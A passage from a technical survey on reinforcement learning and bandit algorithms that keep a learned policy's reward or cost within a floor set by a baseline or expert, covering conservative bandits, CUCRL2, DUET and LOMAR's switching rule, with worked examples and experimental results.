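For example, suppose d is 10 and the program has incurred a cost of 4. Ignoring the discount that SOOPER applies to later costs, the program accepts a proposal whose estimated future cost is 5 and rejects one whose estimate is 7. The estimate serves as a reserve, but it starts from the real state, so the program doesn't need the expert's virtual state.

SOOPER learns the dynamics from data and adds a penalty to the estimated cost wherever its model is uncertain. It doesn't require the expert to keep nearby states close together, but its theory assumes known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics. The guarantee holds with high probability and bounds only the expected cost, so a single episode can exceed d. A designer could set d to 1.2 times the expert's average cost, but this would not protect each run as ACRL does.

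In practice, Wendl and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, a measure that lacks the theory's guarantee. They tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and ended with about twice the expert's reward.

CALF-Wrapper's basic guarantee is that the system eventually reaches a goal, such as an upright pendulum, and it requires neither a model of the dynamics nor Lipschitz constants. The method, described by Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, combines a learned policy with a fallback controller that reaches the goal from any starting state. The wrapper first records the learned policy's estimate of future reward in the starting state as a reference value. When the current estimate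 exceeds the reference by at least a margin ν, the learned policy acts and the current estimate becomes the new reference. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the wrapper sometimes picks the learned policy at random, with a probability that shrinks over time.

The proof bounds how many times the reference can rise. If the estimates can't exceed 0, the first one is −100 and ν is 1, the reference can rise at most 100 times. The random choices also stop eventually, because their probabilities sum to a finite number. The fallback then stays in control permanently and reaches the goal from wherever the learned policy left the system.

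This works even if the estimates are poor, as long as the program caps them. But the fallback has to succeed from every state, and nothing limits how much reward is lost before the fallback takes over permanently. In the cooling example, CALF-Wrapper could ensure that the room eventually returns to a safe temperature, but the servers might overheat first.

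## When rewards must be learned

LOMAR can test a proposal exactly, because the rewards are known for each arrival. A company trying out a new web page doesn't know how often visitors will click on it until some have seen it, so its program has to estimate the page's average reward from past results. If the program tested proposals with that estimate, it could break the floor whenever the estimate was too high. Conservative methods therefore test with a pessimistic estimate, low enough that the true average is very unlikely to be below it.

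### The conservative bandit test

In Wu and colleagues' main model, the default option has a known average reward μ_0, and each of K alternatives has an unknown average reward between 0 and 1. Playing an alternative returns its average plus random noise. For every t, the average rewards of the options chosen in the first t plays must add up to at least (1 − α)μ_0t.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, goes through four steps in each round:

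1. Compute a confidence interval for each alternative. After s plays of an alternative, the interval extends √(2 ln(Ks³/δ)/s) on either side of its observed average, where δ sets the acceptable chance of failure.
2. Propose the option whose interval has the highest upper end. An upper end can be high because the option pays well or because the program has rarely tried it, so this choice covers both earning and exploring.
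3. Add up the lower ends for all plays so far and for the proposal. Each play of the default counts as μ_0, and negative lower ends count as zero.
4. If the sum is at least (1 − α)μ_0t, where t includes the current play, take the proposal. Otherwise play the default.

The program uses its latest intervals in step 3, so new results also change the value it assigns to old plays.

For example, let μ_0 = 0.5, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose there is one alternative, whose observed average stays at 0.6. Each default play adds 0.05 to the budget. For roughly the first 90 trials, the alternative's lower end is zero, so each trial uses 0.45 of the budget and requires nine default plays. After that, the lower end starts to rise.

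| Trials so far | Lower end of the interval | Total default plays needed before the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 870 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 1,390 |
| 650 | 0.34 | 1,470 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 1,360 |
| 2,400 | 0.45 | 0 |

The requirement peaks after about 650 trials, and from then on the program never has to return to the default. The uncertainty about the alternative's total reward grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of trials, while its surplus over the floor grows by 0.15 with every trial. The alternative was better than the default from the start, so the 1,470 default plays lost 0.1 each only because the alternative's reward had to be learned.

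### Why the floor holds and what it costs

The earlier induction for the company with the 90% revenue floor also applies to the true budget here, which the program can't observe. The induction requires every interval to contain its true average in every round. Each true average is then at least as high as the lower end used in the test, so an accepted proposal can't make the true budget negative. Because this one assumption covers all rounds, the chance of failure doesn't build up over time.

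Wu and colleagues state that the floor holds throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. For the simple interval formula above, the chances of failure add up to 2.4δ rather than δ, so setting δ to about 0.02 keeps the chance that any interval fails to at most 5%.

With the same probability, the regret after n rounds is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ_0),

where L grows logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of the same learner without a floor. Wu and colleagues also prove that some cost of this kind is unavoidable. If an algorithm always meets the floor in expectation after n rounds, then for some set of averages its expected regret is at least the larger of √(Kn)/7.2 and K/(51.5αμ_0), provided that n is large enough. With K = 10, n = 10,000, μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, these values are 44 and 4, so ordinary learning accounts for the lower bound. At α = 0.005 the second value rises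 to 78, and the floor becomes the main obstacle.

If the default's average reward, μ_0, is also unknown, the program needs an interval for it and should avoid counting that uncertainty twice. Suppose the program has played the default in 80 of 100 rounds and the floor is 90% of the default's total. The default then contributes 80μ_0 − 90μ_0 = −10μ_0 to the budget, so an error of 0.1 in μ_0 changes the budget by 1. If the program instead used a low estimate for the 80 plays and a high one for the floor, each off by 0.1, it would set aside 17. Wu and colleagues combine the two terms before applying the interval, and their regret bound keeps the same order as when μ_0 is known.

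The same accounting could extend LOMAR to learned rewards, although the published algorithm doesn't include this. An assignment that both LOMAR and the expert made would count as 1 − ρ times a low estimate of its reward. Where their choices differed, the test would use a low estimate for LOMAR's choice and a high one for the expert's. If the intervals were valid, the earlier induction would apply to the true averages. The expert's choices must not depend on the learned estimates, because LOMAR's experiments would then change the virtual run.

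Intervals don't help if the alternatives' rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. For this case, Wu and colleagues assume a default with a known constant reward. Much like Du and colleagues' method, theirs keeps the floor on every run by assuming that the proposal will earn nothing. But the extra regret from the floor in their bound grows with 1/(αμ_0)² instead of 1/(αμ_0), a factor of 400 instead of 20 in the example. They leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could avoid this.

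### Reducing the caution

In practice, much of the regret added by the reward floor comes from loose estimates. Garcelon and colleagues simulated a version of Conservative UCB that used the true averages in its test, and its regret was almost the same as with no floor. Their algorithm makes two changes to bring its regret closer to that level.

It estimates the total reward of past trials directly, instead of adding up a lower bound for each option. Suppose a program tries each of ten options 100 times. Ten safety margins, each proportional to √100, add up to 100 units. One margin for all 1,000 trials is proportional to √1,000, or about 32 units, because errors in the estimates for different options partly cancel.

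The algorithm also picks the option with the highest upper end among all those that pass the test, instead of returning to the default as soon as the favourite fails. In a simulation with ten options and α = 0.05, the better estimate alone reduced regret by 43%, the wider choice alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. These figures are for the problem, out of 70, where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage.

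A program can also reduce the number of default plays it needs by calculating the largest deficit that learning could cause. Suppose a learner's regret after m of its own plays is never more than R(m). The best option is at least as good as the default, so those plays can reduce the budget by at most R(m) − αμ_0m. With R(m) = 2√m and αμ_0 = 0.05, this deficit peaks at 20 after 400 plays. The program therefore needs 400 default plays in total, however long it runs. BudgetFirst instead builds up enough budget to cover the regret of the whole period. Over a million rounds, that regret is 2,000, and covering it takes 40,000 default plays.

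This argument treats the learner as a black box, so it applies to any learner whose regret bound holds at every point in time. In 2022, Yunchang Yang and others published a general reduction of conservative problems to ordinary ones, along with lower bounds for the cumulative floor.

### Options described by features

Separate intervals are impractical when there are thousands of options or when the options change with every visitor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each option by a list of d features, such as an advertisement's topic and the visitor's age. An option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights shared by all options, so a click on one advertisement also provides information about similar ones.

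Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of all the weights that are plausible given the data. It proposes the option that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, and accepts it only if the floor would hold under the least favourable ones. The test applies the same weights to all past choices. Suppose the program has chosen two options, and the data show that one pays 0.2 and the other 0.8, but not which is which. Adding each option's lowest plausible reward would give 0.4, but the total is 1 under any plausible weights.

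Kazerouni and colleagues prove that CLUCB meets its reward floor at all times with probability at least 1 − δ and plays the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. The number is limited because, as in the table above, growing surpluses eventually outweigh the uncertainty. Enforcing the floor therefore adds a constant to the regret, which otherwise grows roughly with √T over T rounds. In simulations with 100 options, CLUCB always met the floor, while the same learner without the test violated it in many of the first 1,000 rounds.

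### When the baseline has to recover first

In a Markov decision process, following the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately, because the baseline may first have to return to a state where it can earn reward.

Suppose a delivery robot's baseline policy earns 1 per step in a busy district. With α = 0.1, 100 steps build up a budget of 10. The robot then explores an empty road and earns nothing, which uses 0.9 of the budget per step. A bandit test would allow 11 such steps. But if the robot turns round after 6 steps, the budget is 4.6, and the 6 steps back use another 5.4. This leaves the robot 0.8 below the floor, even though it followed the baseline all the way back. It could safely have explored for only 5 steps before turning round.

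CUCRL2, the algorithm from *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, allows for this. It uses a policy's gain (its long-run average reward per step) and its span, which measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward. Over t steps, a policy with gain g and span s has an expected total reward between gt − s and gt + s. For the robot's baseline, starting 6 steps away lowers the total by 6, so the span is at least 6.

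CUCRL2 works in episodes of varying length and runs one policy in each. At the start of an episode, it builds a range of plausible models from its data and proposes the policy with the highest gain under the most favourable model. It then evaluates the proposal and all earlier policies pessimistically. The test that follows from the paper's bounds is

(T_1g_1 − s_1) + … + (T_kg_k − s_k) ≥ (1 − α)(tg_b + s_b).

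Here T_j is the length of episode j, g_j and s_j are the pessimistic gain and the matching span of its policy, and g_b and s_b are the baseline's gain and span, which are known from historical data. If the proposed policy fails the test, the program runs the baseline for the episode. The length of the coming episode isn't known in advance, but CUCRL2 limits it to at most one step longer than the last, so the test can allow for the worst case.

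The formula printed in the paper compares past episodes with the baseline's full gain instead of 1 − α times that gain. Under that formula, running the baseline would never build up a budget. The proof uses the version with 1 − α.

With high probability, CUCRL2's regret is of order √T, as it would be without a floor. But the bound on the number of baseline steps is also of order √T, whereas in bandits it is constant or logarithmic. The theory requires every policy to reach every state eventually, so no policy may leave the robot permanently stuck. The bound depends on the longest expected travel time between two states under any policy, which can be very long. Whether a better algorithm could avoid this is an open question.

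This difficulty does not arise if every episode has a fixed length and starts from the same state. Each baseline episode then adds to the budget as in a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

In an inventory simulation with a good but not optimal baseline, CUCRL2 never fell below the floor at any tested value of α. Without the test, the same learner often fell below it during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

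CUCRL2 needs a model of the environment to evaluate policies it is not currently running. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) gives the first regret bound for conservative exploration without such a model. It uses importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's reward by giving more weight to past runs that the new policy would likely have produced.

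### A floor in every episode

The methods so far allow high rewards in some periods to offset low rewards in others. That is reasonable for a company's revenue, but a hospital can't make up for treating one patient poorly by treating nine others well. A stricter guarantee sets a lower bound on the expected reward of each episode.

The program can no longer save up a budget, so it has to explore by mixing. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyze a method called S-OPS that limits the expected cost of each episode. Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline costs at most 8, and the pessimistic estimate for a proposed policy is 14. S-OPS runs the baseline with probability

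(14 − 10)/(14 − 8) = 2/3

and the proposal otherwise. The expected cost is then at most 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 14 = 10. The program can thus collect data on a policy before it has shown the policy to be safe. The promise covers the average over the coin toss, however, so a patient who gets the untested treatment has no such protection.

The same method can provide a reward floor if the cost of each step is defined as 1 minus its reward. If the floor is (1 − α) times the baseline's expected reward, the baseline's safety margin d is α times its expected reward. In a bandit, each default play adds the same amount to the budget.

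A small margin makes learning slow because the program has to run the baseline most of the time. Zuo and Stradi propose first using the baseline to find a safer policy, then mixing with that policy instead of the baseline. If ρ is the largest margin any policy has, their method's regret over T episodes is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), apart from logarithmic factors, compared with √T/d for S-OPS. If ρ is ten times d, the main term is a tenth as large. They also prove a matching lower bound.

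*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) presents StepMix, an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps reward at or above a floor in every episode. This requirement adds only a constant to the algorithm's regret bound, and the constant matches the lower bound for the weaker requirement that only cumulative reward stay above a floor. So, at least in this setting, enforcing the floor in every episode need not add much more regret than enforcing it on the total.

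When actions are continuous, a program can combine the baseline with exploration in a single action. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* starts by adding a small random change to each baseline action. The change is small enough to keep the expected reward above the floor for that round, but the program can still learn from it which directions give higher rewards.

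### When users only compare

Some programs don't receive numerical rewards. A chatbot may show a user two answers and record only which one the user prefers. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) study this kind of feedback in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*. In their model, each item has an unknown utility, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their utilities.

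When a program learns from comparisons, using CLUCB's test unchanged can provably lead to linear regret, meaning that the program keeps losing a fixed amount per round on average. Comparisons don't show whether all utilities are higher or lower by the same amount, so more data doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Suppose the baseline has a utility of 1, the floor is 0.9 per round, and a better item has a utility of 1.2. If the program can prove from comparisons only that the better item is worth at least 0.5, each use of that item uses up 0.4 of the budget, while each use of the baseline adds 0.1. The program then has to use the baseline in four rounds out of five, however much data it collects.

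Knowing the baseline's utility doesn't help by itself, because CLUCB doesn't combine it with the comparisons. Deb and colleagues note that a modified test could combine them by estimating how much better an item is than the baseline. Their own solution avoids absolute utilities by scoring each item on its probability of beating the best available item, so the highest possible score is 1/2. The running total of the better item's score in each pair must stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

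For linear utilities, their algorithm, MaxInP-BC, proposes the pair of promising items whose comparison would be most informative. If the pair's average utility is at most c below the best item's, accepting it adds at least

1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α)s_b

to the budget, where s_b is the baseline's score. With α = 0.1, s_b = 0.4 and c = 1, the result is −0.11. A fallback to the baseline adds 0.04, so an empty budget needs three fallbacks before the pair can pass.

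MaxInP-BC pairs the baseline with an informative partner, because showing the baseline twice would make the user's choice random and the program would learn nothing. The pair meets the floor whatever the partner is, since only the better item counts. This is also a weakness of the guarantee, because a user may still see one poor answer in every pair.

With high probability, the floor holds in all rounds and adds only a constant to the regret. In simulations with α = 0.05, the version without a floor fell to 84% of the baseline's total score and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the version without a floor. Deb and colleagues had tuned both algorithms to use much narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these results.

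### A nearly fixed loss instead of a percentage

The floors above are percentages of the baseline's reward. An additive guarantee instead keeps the total loss against the baseline almost constant. In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) present COMPASS-Hedge, whose expected loss against the baseline grows only with the square of log T. Their later algorithm, DUET, from *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, reduces this growth to log T with less feedback. The table compares a 10% allowance for a baseline that earns 0.5 per round with DUET's bound. It assumes that each action is a single option, the loss in one round is at most 1, and the baseline plays every option at least 10% of the time.

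| Rounds | 10% of the baseline's reward | DUET's bound on expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 56 |

DUET's allowance is larger only at the start. An additive promise also stops default plays from making room for more exploration, as they do in conservative bandits. Losing at most B over T rounds is the same as setting αμ_0 to B/T, so by the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, the regret can reach KT/(51.5B). If B grows like log T, this is of order T/log T, as in the earlier limit on additive promises.

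COMPASS-Hedge avoids the problem because it receives the result of every option after each round, including those it didn't choose, so it doesn't have to give up reward to explore. Similarly, an investor can see the returns of all listed shares without buying them. The algorithm doesn't have to be told in advance how long it will run or whether the losses are random or chosen by an adversary. If the adversary reacts to the algorithm's choices, the theory assumes a limit on how strongly it can react.

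DUET sees only the losses of the options it picks, which is why Hu and colleagues need the baseline to try every option some of the time. In each round, DUET follows either its learner or the baseline at random. The learner starts with a weight of 1/2, and two tests adjust it:

- If the learner's estimated regret exceeds its current limit, DUET doubles the limit and restarts with a smaller weight.
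- Otherwise, if the baseline has done much worse than the best fixed action, DUET doubles the learner's weight, up to 1.

A stage is the period between two restarts of the limit. If the loss in each round is at most 1, the learner's estimated loss relative to the baseline is at most 2 at its first weight in a stage. It must gain more than 3 to reach the next weight, where it can lose at most 4, and then more than 6 to reach the following weight, where it can lose at most 8. These gains offset enough of the later losses to keep the total loss for the stage at 2 or less, and the number of stages grows only logarithmically. Unlike the floor in Conservative UCB, this protection holds only on average over runs.

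The reward given up to meet DUET's condition on the baseline can exceed DUET's loss against that baseline. Suppose a company's existing page earns 0.5 per visitor and nine alternatives earn 0.3 on average. To satisfy the condition, the company could define the baseline as showing each alternative to 1% of visitors and the existing page to the rest. This baseline earns 0.482 per visitor. Over a million visitors, DUET's expected loss against it is at most 62, but the baseline itself earns 18,000 less than the existing page would have. DUET's additive bound therefore guarantees about 96.4% of the existing page's expected reward.

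## Training the policy, setting ρ and B, and reading the results

LOMAR trains its network before deployment, on stored instances where a bad assignment does no harm. Training can therefore ignore the reward floor, which the switching rule enforces later. But the proof holds for any network, good or bad, so it doesn't show how far the reward will exceed the floor. That depends largely on how well the policy's proposals work with the switching rule.

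### Why a policy trained alone suits the switch badly

A policy trained without the switch learns to plan as if all its actions will be executed. The switch may allow only part of a plan, and that part may be the least valuable.

Suppose ρ is 0.8, B is 0, and LOMAR and Greedy have each earned 10 from the same assignments. Items a and b each have one unit left. Four more arrivals come, in a pattern that was common in the network's training data.

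| Arrival | Greedy | Policy alone | Same policy under the switch | Policy suited to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at a | takes it | skips | skips | takes it |
| 2 at b | takes it | skips | takes it (skip rejected) | skips |
| 2.5 at a | a is full | takes it | takes it | a is full |
| 5 at b | b is full | takes it | b is full | takes it |
| Final total | 14 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 17 |

The policy trained without the switch would save both items. Its first skip passes the test because 10 is more than 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, but its second fails because 10 is less than 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. The first skip gains 0.5 on item a but uses up the permitted loss, so the policy can't gain 3 on item b. A policy trained with the switch could learn to take the first arrival, which would raise its total to 12 and allow the more valuable skip to pass.

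Li and colleagues therefore train the network with the switch in place. The inputs they list for the network are the rewards on offer and statistics about the instance so far, such as the share of items already matched, the share of arrivals skipped and the reward collected. They don't include the margin by which a proposal would pass the test, so the network has to infer from these statistics what the switch will allow. A designer could add the margin as an input without affecting the guarantee.

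### Why a hard switch stalls training

Training fails at the start if LOMAR runs with the switch exactly as in use and the network is rewarded for the final total. An untrained network's proposals are more or less random, and with a high ρ and no slack, the switch rejects nearly all of them. The expert then makes the decisions, so the total is the same whatever the network proposed, and the reward doesn't show which proposals were good.

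The remedy is to make the switch random during training. Let M be the margin that a proposal would leave, meaning the left side of the test minus the right side. LOMAR follows the proposal with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−M/t)),

a sigmoid function of the margin. The temperature t controls how sharply p changes around a margin of zero. The proposals in the earlier log had margins of 0.5, −1 and −2. At three illustrative temperatures, training would follow them this often:

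| Margin | t = 2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 73% | 99% |
| −1 | 38% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| −2 | 27% | 2% | under 0.01% |

Training starts at a high temperature, so the random switch often follows even proposals that fail the test, and the network can learn from the results. As the temperature falls, the switch behaves more like the exact test. LOMAR applies the exact test in deployment, so the randomness in training doesn't weaken the lower bound on reward.

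The formula for the network's updates shows how this avoids the stall. During training, the network picks its proposals at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. If it gives action x the probability q(x), the chance that LOMAR takes x is

p · q(x) + (1 − p) · e(x),

where e(x) is 1 if x is the fallback action and 0 otherwise. Training makes an action more likely by adjusting the network to raise the logarithm of this probability, in proportion to the reward that followed. When x is the fallback action, the switch multiplies the usual adjustment by

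p · q(x) / (p · q(x) + 1 − p).

With q(x) = 0.2 and p = 0.38, this factor is about 0.11, so the network still learns a little from a decision made mostly by the expert. If a hard switch rejects the proposal, p is 0 and the factor is 0. When x is any action other than the expert's, the term with e(x) is 0 and the network gets the full adjustment.

Equation 4 in the LOMAR paper gives this formula with the two weights swapped. It defines p as the probability of following the learned policy, but multiplies the expert's probabilities by p and the learned policy's by 1 − p. At a temperature of 0.1, training with the printed formula would almost always follow an unsafe proposal with a margin of −1, but would follow a safe one with a margin of 0.5 less than 1% of the time. This is probably a misprint, but anyone reimplementing the method should check the weights in the official code, which Li, Yang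 and Ren (2023) published with the paper. Training with the swapped weights wouldn't affect the floor, but it could lower the average reward.

With free disposal, the procedure is the same except that M comes from the free-disposal test. Training took about as long as it did without the switch, usually less than eight hours on a single Nvidia K80, an old graphics processor.

### The movie test

The movie instances described earlier came from the MovieLens dataset. Every movie had a capacity of 1, and the highest possible reward was 5. Li and colleagues trained on 20,000 instances and tested on another 1,000, with Greedy as the expert. They computed OPT for each instance with an optimization program and recorded the lowest ratio of each method's reward to OPT.

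| Method | Average reward | Worst ratio to OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 12.909 | 0.544 |
| Greedy alone | 11.000 | 0.723 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.4 | 12.364 | 0.819 |

LOMAR kept about 70% of the learned policy's advantage over Greedy, and its worst result was better than the worst result of either one. This can happen because the learned policy and Greedy can do badly on different instances. Most of the benefit came from the switch, and switch-aware training added very little here, since the policy trained without the switch already averaged 12.3 when run with it at ρ = 0.4.

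A smaller experiment used online secretary matching (OSM) as the expert. OSM's guarantee assumes that arrivals come in random order, so Li and colleagues took one typical instance and shuffled its arrivals. They averaged the ratio to OPT over 100 random orders and repeated this 100 times. The learned policy averaged 0.979 and OSM 0.846. LOMAR averaged 0.969 at ρ = 0.2, 0.943 at 0.4, 0.910 at 0.6 and 0.880 at 0.8. These averages are 0.007 to 0.017 higher than the expected result of running OSM with probability ρ and the learned policy otherwise. The experiment used only one instance, so the results may not hold for others.

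For free disposal, the instances had 5 movies and 60 users, and only the highest reward for each movie counted.

| Method | Average reward | Worst ratio to OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 8.172 | 0.623 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.2 | 7.764 | 0.738 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.4 | 7.712 | 0.738 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.6 | 7.298 | 0.738 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.8 | 7.256 | 0.729 |
| Greedy alone | 6.932 | 0.678 |

Here even a weak floor (ρ = 0.2) reduced average reward by 5% relative to the learned policy. A coin toss with the same ρ would have averaged 7.9. LOMAR was slightly ahead of the coin toss at ρ = 0.4 and 0.8 but behind it at 0.6. Its worst ratios were again better than those of both policies it combines.

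### Crowdsourcing with and without a shift

The crowdsourcing test used the gMission dataset, with the problem size increased from 10 workers and 60 tasks to 100 of each. Each version of LOMAR in the table uses the same ρ in training and testing.

| Method | Same size: average | Same size: worst ratio | Larger: average | Larger: worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 5.819 | 0.604 | 32.938 | 0.576 |
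| LOMAR, ρ = 0.4 | 5.573 | 0.598 | 37.030 | 0.707 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.6 | 5.420 | 0.619 | 38.518 | 0.762 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.8 | 5.110 | 0.521 | 39.385 | 0.794 |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.9 | 4.839 | 0.540 | 40.332 | 0.798 |
| Greedy alone | 4.508 | 0.432 | 40.830 | 0.824 |

On instances of the size used in training, the learned policy beats Greedy on both average reward and worst ratio, so hedging mostly lowers reward. At ρ = 0.8, LOMAR's average is 12% below the learned policy's, and its worst ratio is also lower. A stricter floor keeps LOMAR closer to Greedy, which doesn't help when Greedy's worst results are worse than the learned policy's.

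The larger instances show the opposite. Greedy is better on both measures. LOMAR improves with every increase in ρ but never matches Greedy, so someone who knew about the shift in advance would have used Greedy.

Switch-aware training also matters much more after the shift. At ρ = 0.4, it raised the average by 10%, from 33.6 to 37.0, compared with 0.4% on instances of the familiar size. In the earlier comparison, where the switch used the policy trained alone, a coin toss had higher averages than LOMAR on the large instances. With switch-aware training, LOMAR's averages are higher, by 0.9 at ρ = 0.4 and by 0.1 at ρ = 0.8. One likely reason is that a network trained under a strict switch learns to make proposals closer to Greedy's, and Greedy's rule works at any size. The best policy for ρ = 0.4 on the large instances was one trained at ρ = 0.9, which averaged 38.5.

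### Proved floors and observed worst cases

LOMAR's worst ratio of 0.819 in the movie test is much higher than the theorem guarantees. By the same calculation as before, the floor at ρ = 0.4 is 0.067 of OPT for rewards between 1 and 5, and 0.289 on the 1,000 test instances, where Greedy's worst ratio was 0.723. The 0.819 depends on the network and the test instances.

The 1,000 tests give 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of new instances will have a ratio below the observed figure, provided they come from the same source as the test set. But 0.3% of a million instances is 3,000, and only the floor limits how bad the results on those could be. If the source changes, the 0.3% limit no longer applies.

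A worst ratio comes from a single instance, so small differences between methods mean little. On the familiar crowdsourcing instances, LOMAR's worst ratio is 0.598, 0.619, 0.521 and 0.540 as ρ rises. The guaranteed minimum on the same instances, assuming B = 0, rises steadily from 0.17 to 0.39.

The lowest ratio to the expert's reward is a better check on an implementation than the lowest ratio to OPT, which could be low only because the expert did badly.

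### Choosing ρ and B

The guarantee allows LOMAR to earn less than the expert by at most

(1 − ρ)R^π + B.

A designer can therefore start from the largest loss the organization can bear, and work backwards.

Suppose a company's expert earns between 8,000 and 20,000 a day. The company can accept earning up to 2,000 less than the expert on any day, and it needs 7,000 a day to cover its costs. The permitted loss is greatest on the best days and the total is lowest on the worst ones, so there are two conditions:

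- (1 − ρ) × 20,000 + B ≤ 2,000
- 8,000ρ − B ≥ 7,000

With B = 0, the first condition requires ρ to be at least 0.9 and the second at least 0.875, so the company should choose 0.9. With B = 500, the second condition is stricter and requires ρ to be at least 0.9375.

These two settings differ in how far they let the policy depart from the expert at each point in the day. With B = 0, the budget starts at zero and grows by 10% of the reward for as long as LOMAR copies the expert. With B = 500, the policy can depart from the expert at once, but the budget grows by only 6.25% of the reward. Setting B = 500 therefore allows more deviation until the expert has earned about 13,300, and less after that. It suits a policy that gains most by saving capacity early in the day.

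The slack applies to each instance separately. If every day is a new instance, a slack of 500 allows a loss of 125,000 over 250 days, in addition to the percentage. A company that cares about its yearly total can carry both reward totals over from day to day and grant the slack only once. The proof still works because both sets of records start each day with full capacity and the reserve is zero. The floor then applies to the running total, so after a good month, a single day's reward can fall well below what a daily floor would allow.

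It is risky to start with a low ρ and plan to raise it when the policy begins to fail, because by then the invariant may not hold with the new value. If LOMAR has earned 82 and Greedy 100, with no slack and no reserve, the invariant holds only for ρ up to 0.82. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* notes more generally that designers must set trust parameters before they know the size of the prediction error, and that adjusting them during the run requires a separate proof and a signal that the program can observe in time.

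Among the pairs of ρ and B that keep the possible loss bearable, the designer can pick the one with the best average reward on held-out data. The ρ used in training can be different, and the guarantee doesn't depend on it, so the designer can try several values and keep the best network. On the familiar crowdsourcing instances, the policy that performed best at ρ = 0.6 was trained at ρ = 0.4.

Average reward alone is a poor guide to the floor, because it depends on how often shifts happen. In the two crowdsourcing tests, the learned policy alone earns 29% more than Greedy on familiar instances and 19% less on the larger, unfamiliar ones. LOMAR at ρ = 0.8 earns 13% more and 4% less. As a rough estimate from these figures, LOMAR has the higher average only if more than about half of all instances are unfamiliar. At ρ = 0.4, the threshold is about 35%. An organization that expects fewer shifts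 than that has to decide whether the floor's protection justifies a lower average reward.

### What a floor must cost

According to Li and colleagues, bounding LOMAR's average reward relative to that of the learned policy alone is an open problem. For simpler problems, researchers have worked out exactly how much performance an algorithm must give up to guarantee a floor.

Jin and Ma (2022), in *Online Bipartite Matching with Advice*, study matching in which arrivals come in two batches. The program sees the whole first batch and a suggested matching for it, decides, and then does the same for the second batch without advice. Each item has a fixed reward, whichever arrival it goes to. Robustness R is again the guaranteed share of OPT, here in expectation. Consistency C is the guaranteed share of what the program would have earned by following the advice exactly. Jin and Ma give an algorithm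 that achieves every combination with R between 0 and 3/4 and

√(1 − R) + √(1 − C) = 1,

and prove that no algorithm can do better.

| Guaranteed share of OPT (R) | Best possible share of the advice's reward (C) | C with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.917 |
| 0.50 | 0.914 | 0.833 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The coin toss here is between following the advice and using the best algorithm without advice, which guarantees three quarters of OPT. Guaranteeing a small fraction R of OPT lowers consistency by only about R²/4, so a guarantee of a tenth of OPT gives up about a quarter of a percent of the advice's reward.

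The algorithm computes fractional assignments and then randomly rounds them to whole ones. It spreads the first batch over the items with a penalty that grows as an item fills up, which saves some capacity for the second batch. Many penalties give the same floor, so Jin and Ma use a lower penalty for items that the advice recommends and a higher one for the rest, within the range that preserves the floor.

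The price is much higher when rewards depend on both the item and the arrival, as they do in LOMAR's problem. In the two-batch version, Jin and Ma prove that the best possible trade-off is

R + C = 1,

with R at most 1/2. A guarantee of a quarter of OPT therefore costs a quarter of the advice's reward, and a coin toss is already optimal. The robust side of that coin toss is itself random. Half the time it finds the best matching for the first batch and ignores the second, and half the time it does the reverse. OPT can't earn more from either batch than the best matching for that batch alone, so this earns at least half of OPT on average.

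When every assignment is worth the same, protecting against bad advice gives up less reward when the advice is good. Following the advice and then matching as many of the remaining arrivals as possible already earns at least half of OPT. The best trade-off is R + C = 1.5 for R between 1/2 and 3/4, and a coin toss again achieves it.

Less is known about the exact limits with more than two batches. For matching with divisible arrivals, the 2025 algorithms discussed earlier beat COINFLIP whether items have equal or different rewards. They also extend to advertising budgets when every bid is small compared with the budget. There is a gap between what these algorithms guarantee and the accompanying proven limit for any algorithm, so better algorithms may exist.

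These results show that the reward given up for a guarantee depends heavily on the structure of the rewards, and that a designer shouldn't assume a switching rule will beat a coin toss on average. They don't establish how much reward LOMAR must give up, because its guarantee is a share of the expert's reward on every run, while Jin and Ma's R is a share of OPT on average over the algorithm's random choices.

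Jin and Ma also tested their algorithm on ride-sharing data from Chicago. Compared with trusting the advice completely, setting the floor slightly above zero did only slightly worse when the advice was perfect and much better when it was inaccurate. A floor at or near three quarters of OPT did better than the algorithm without advice, even when the advice was very inaccurate.

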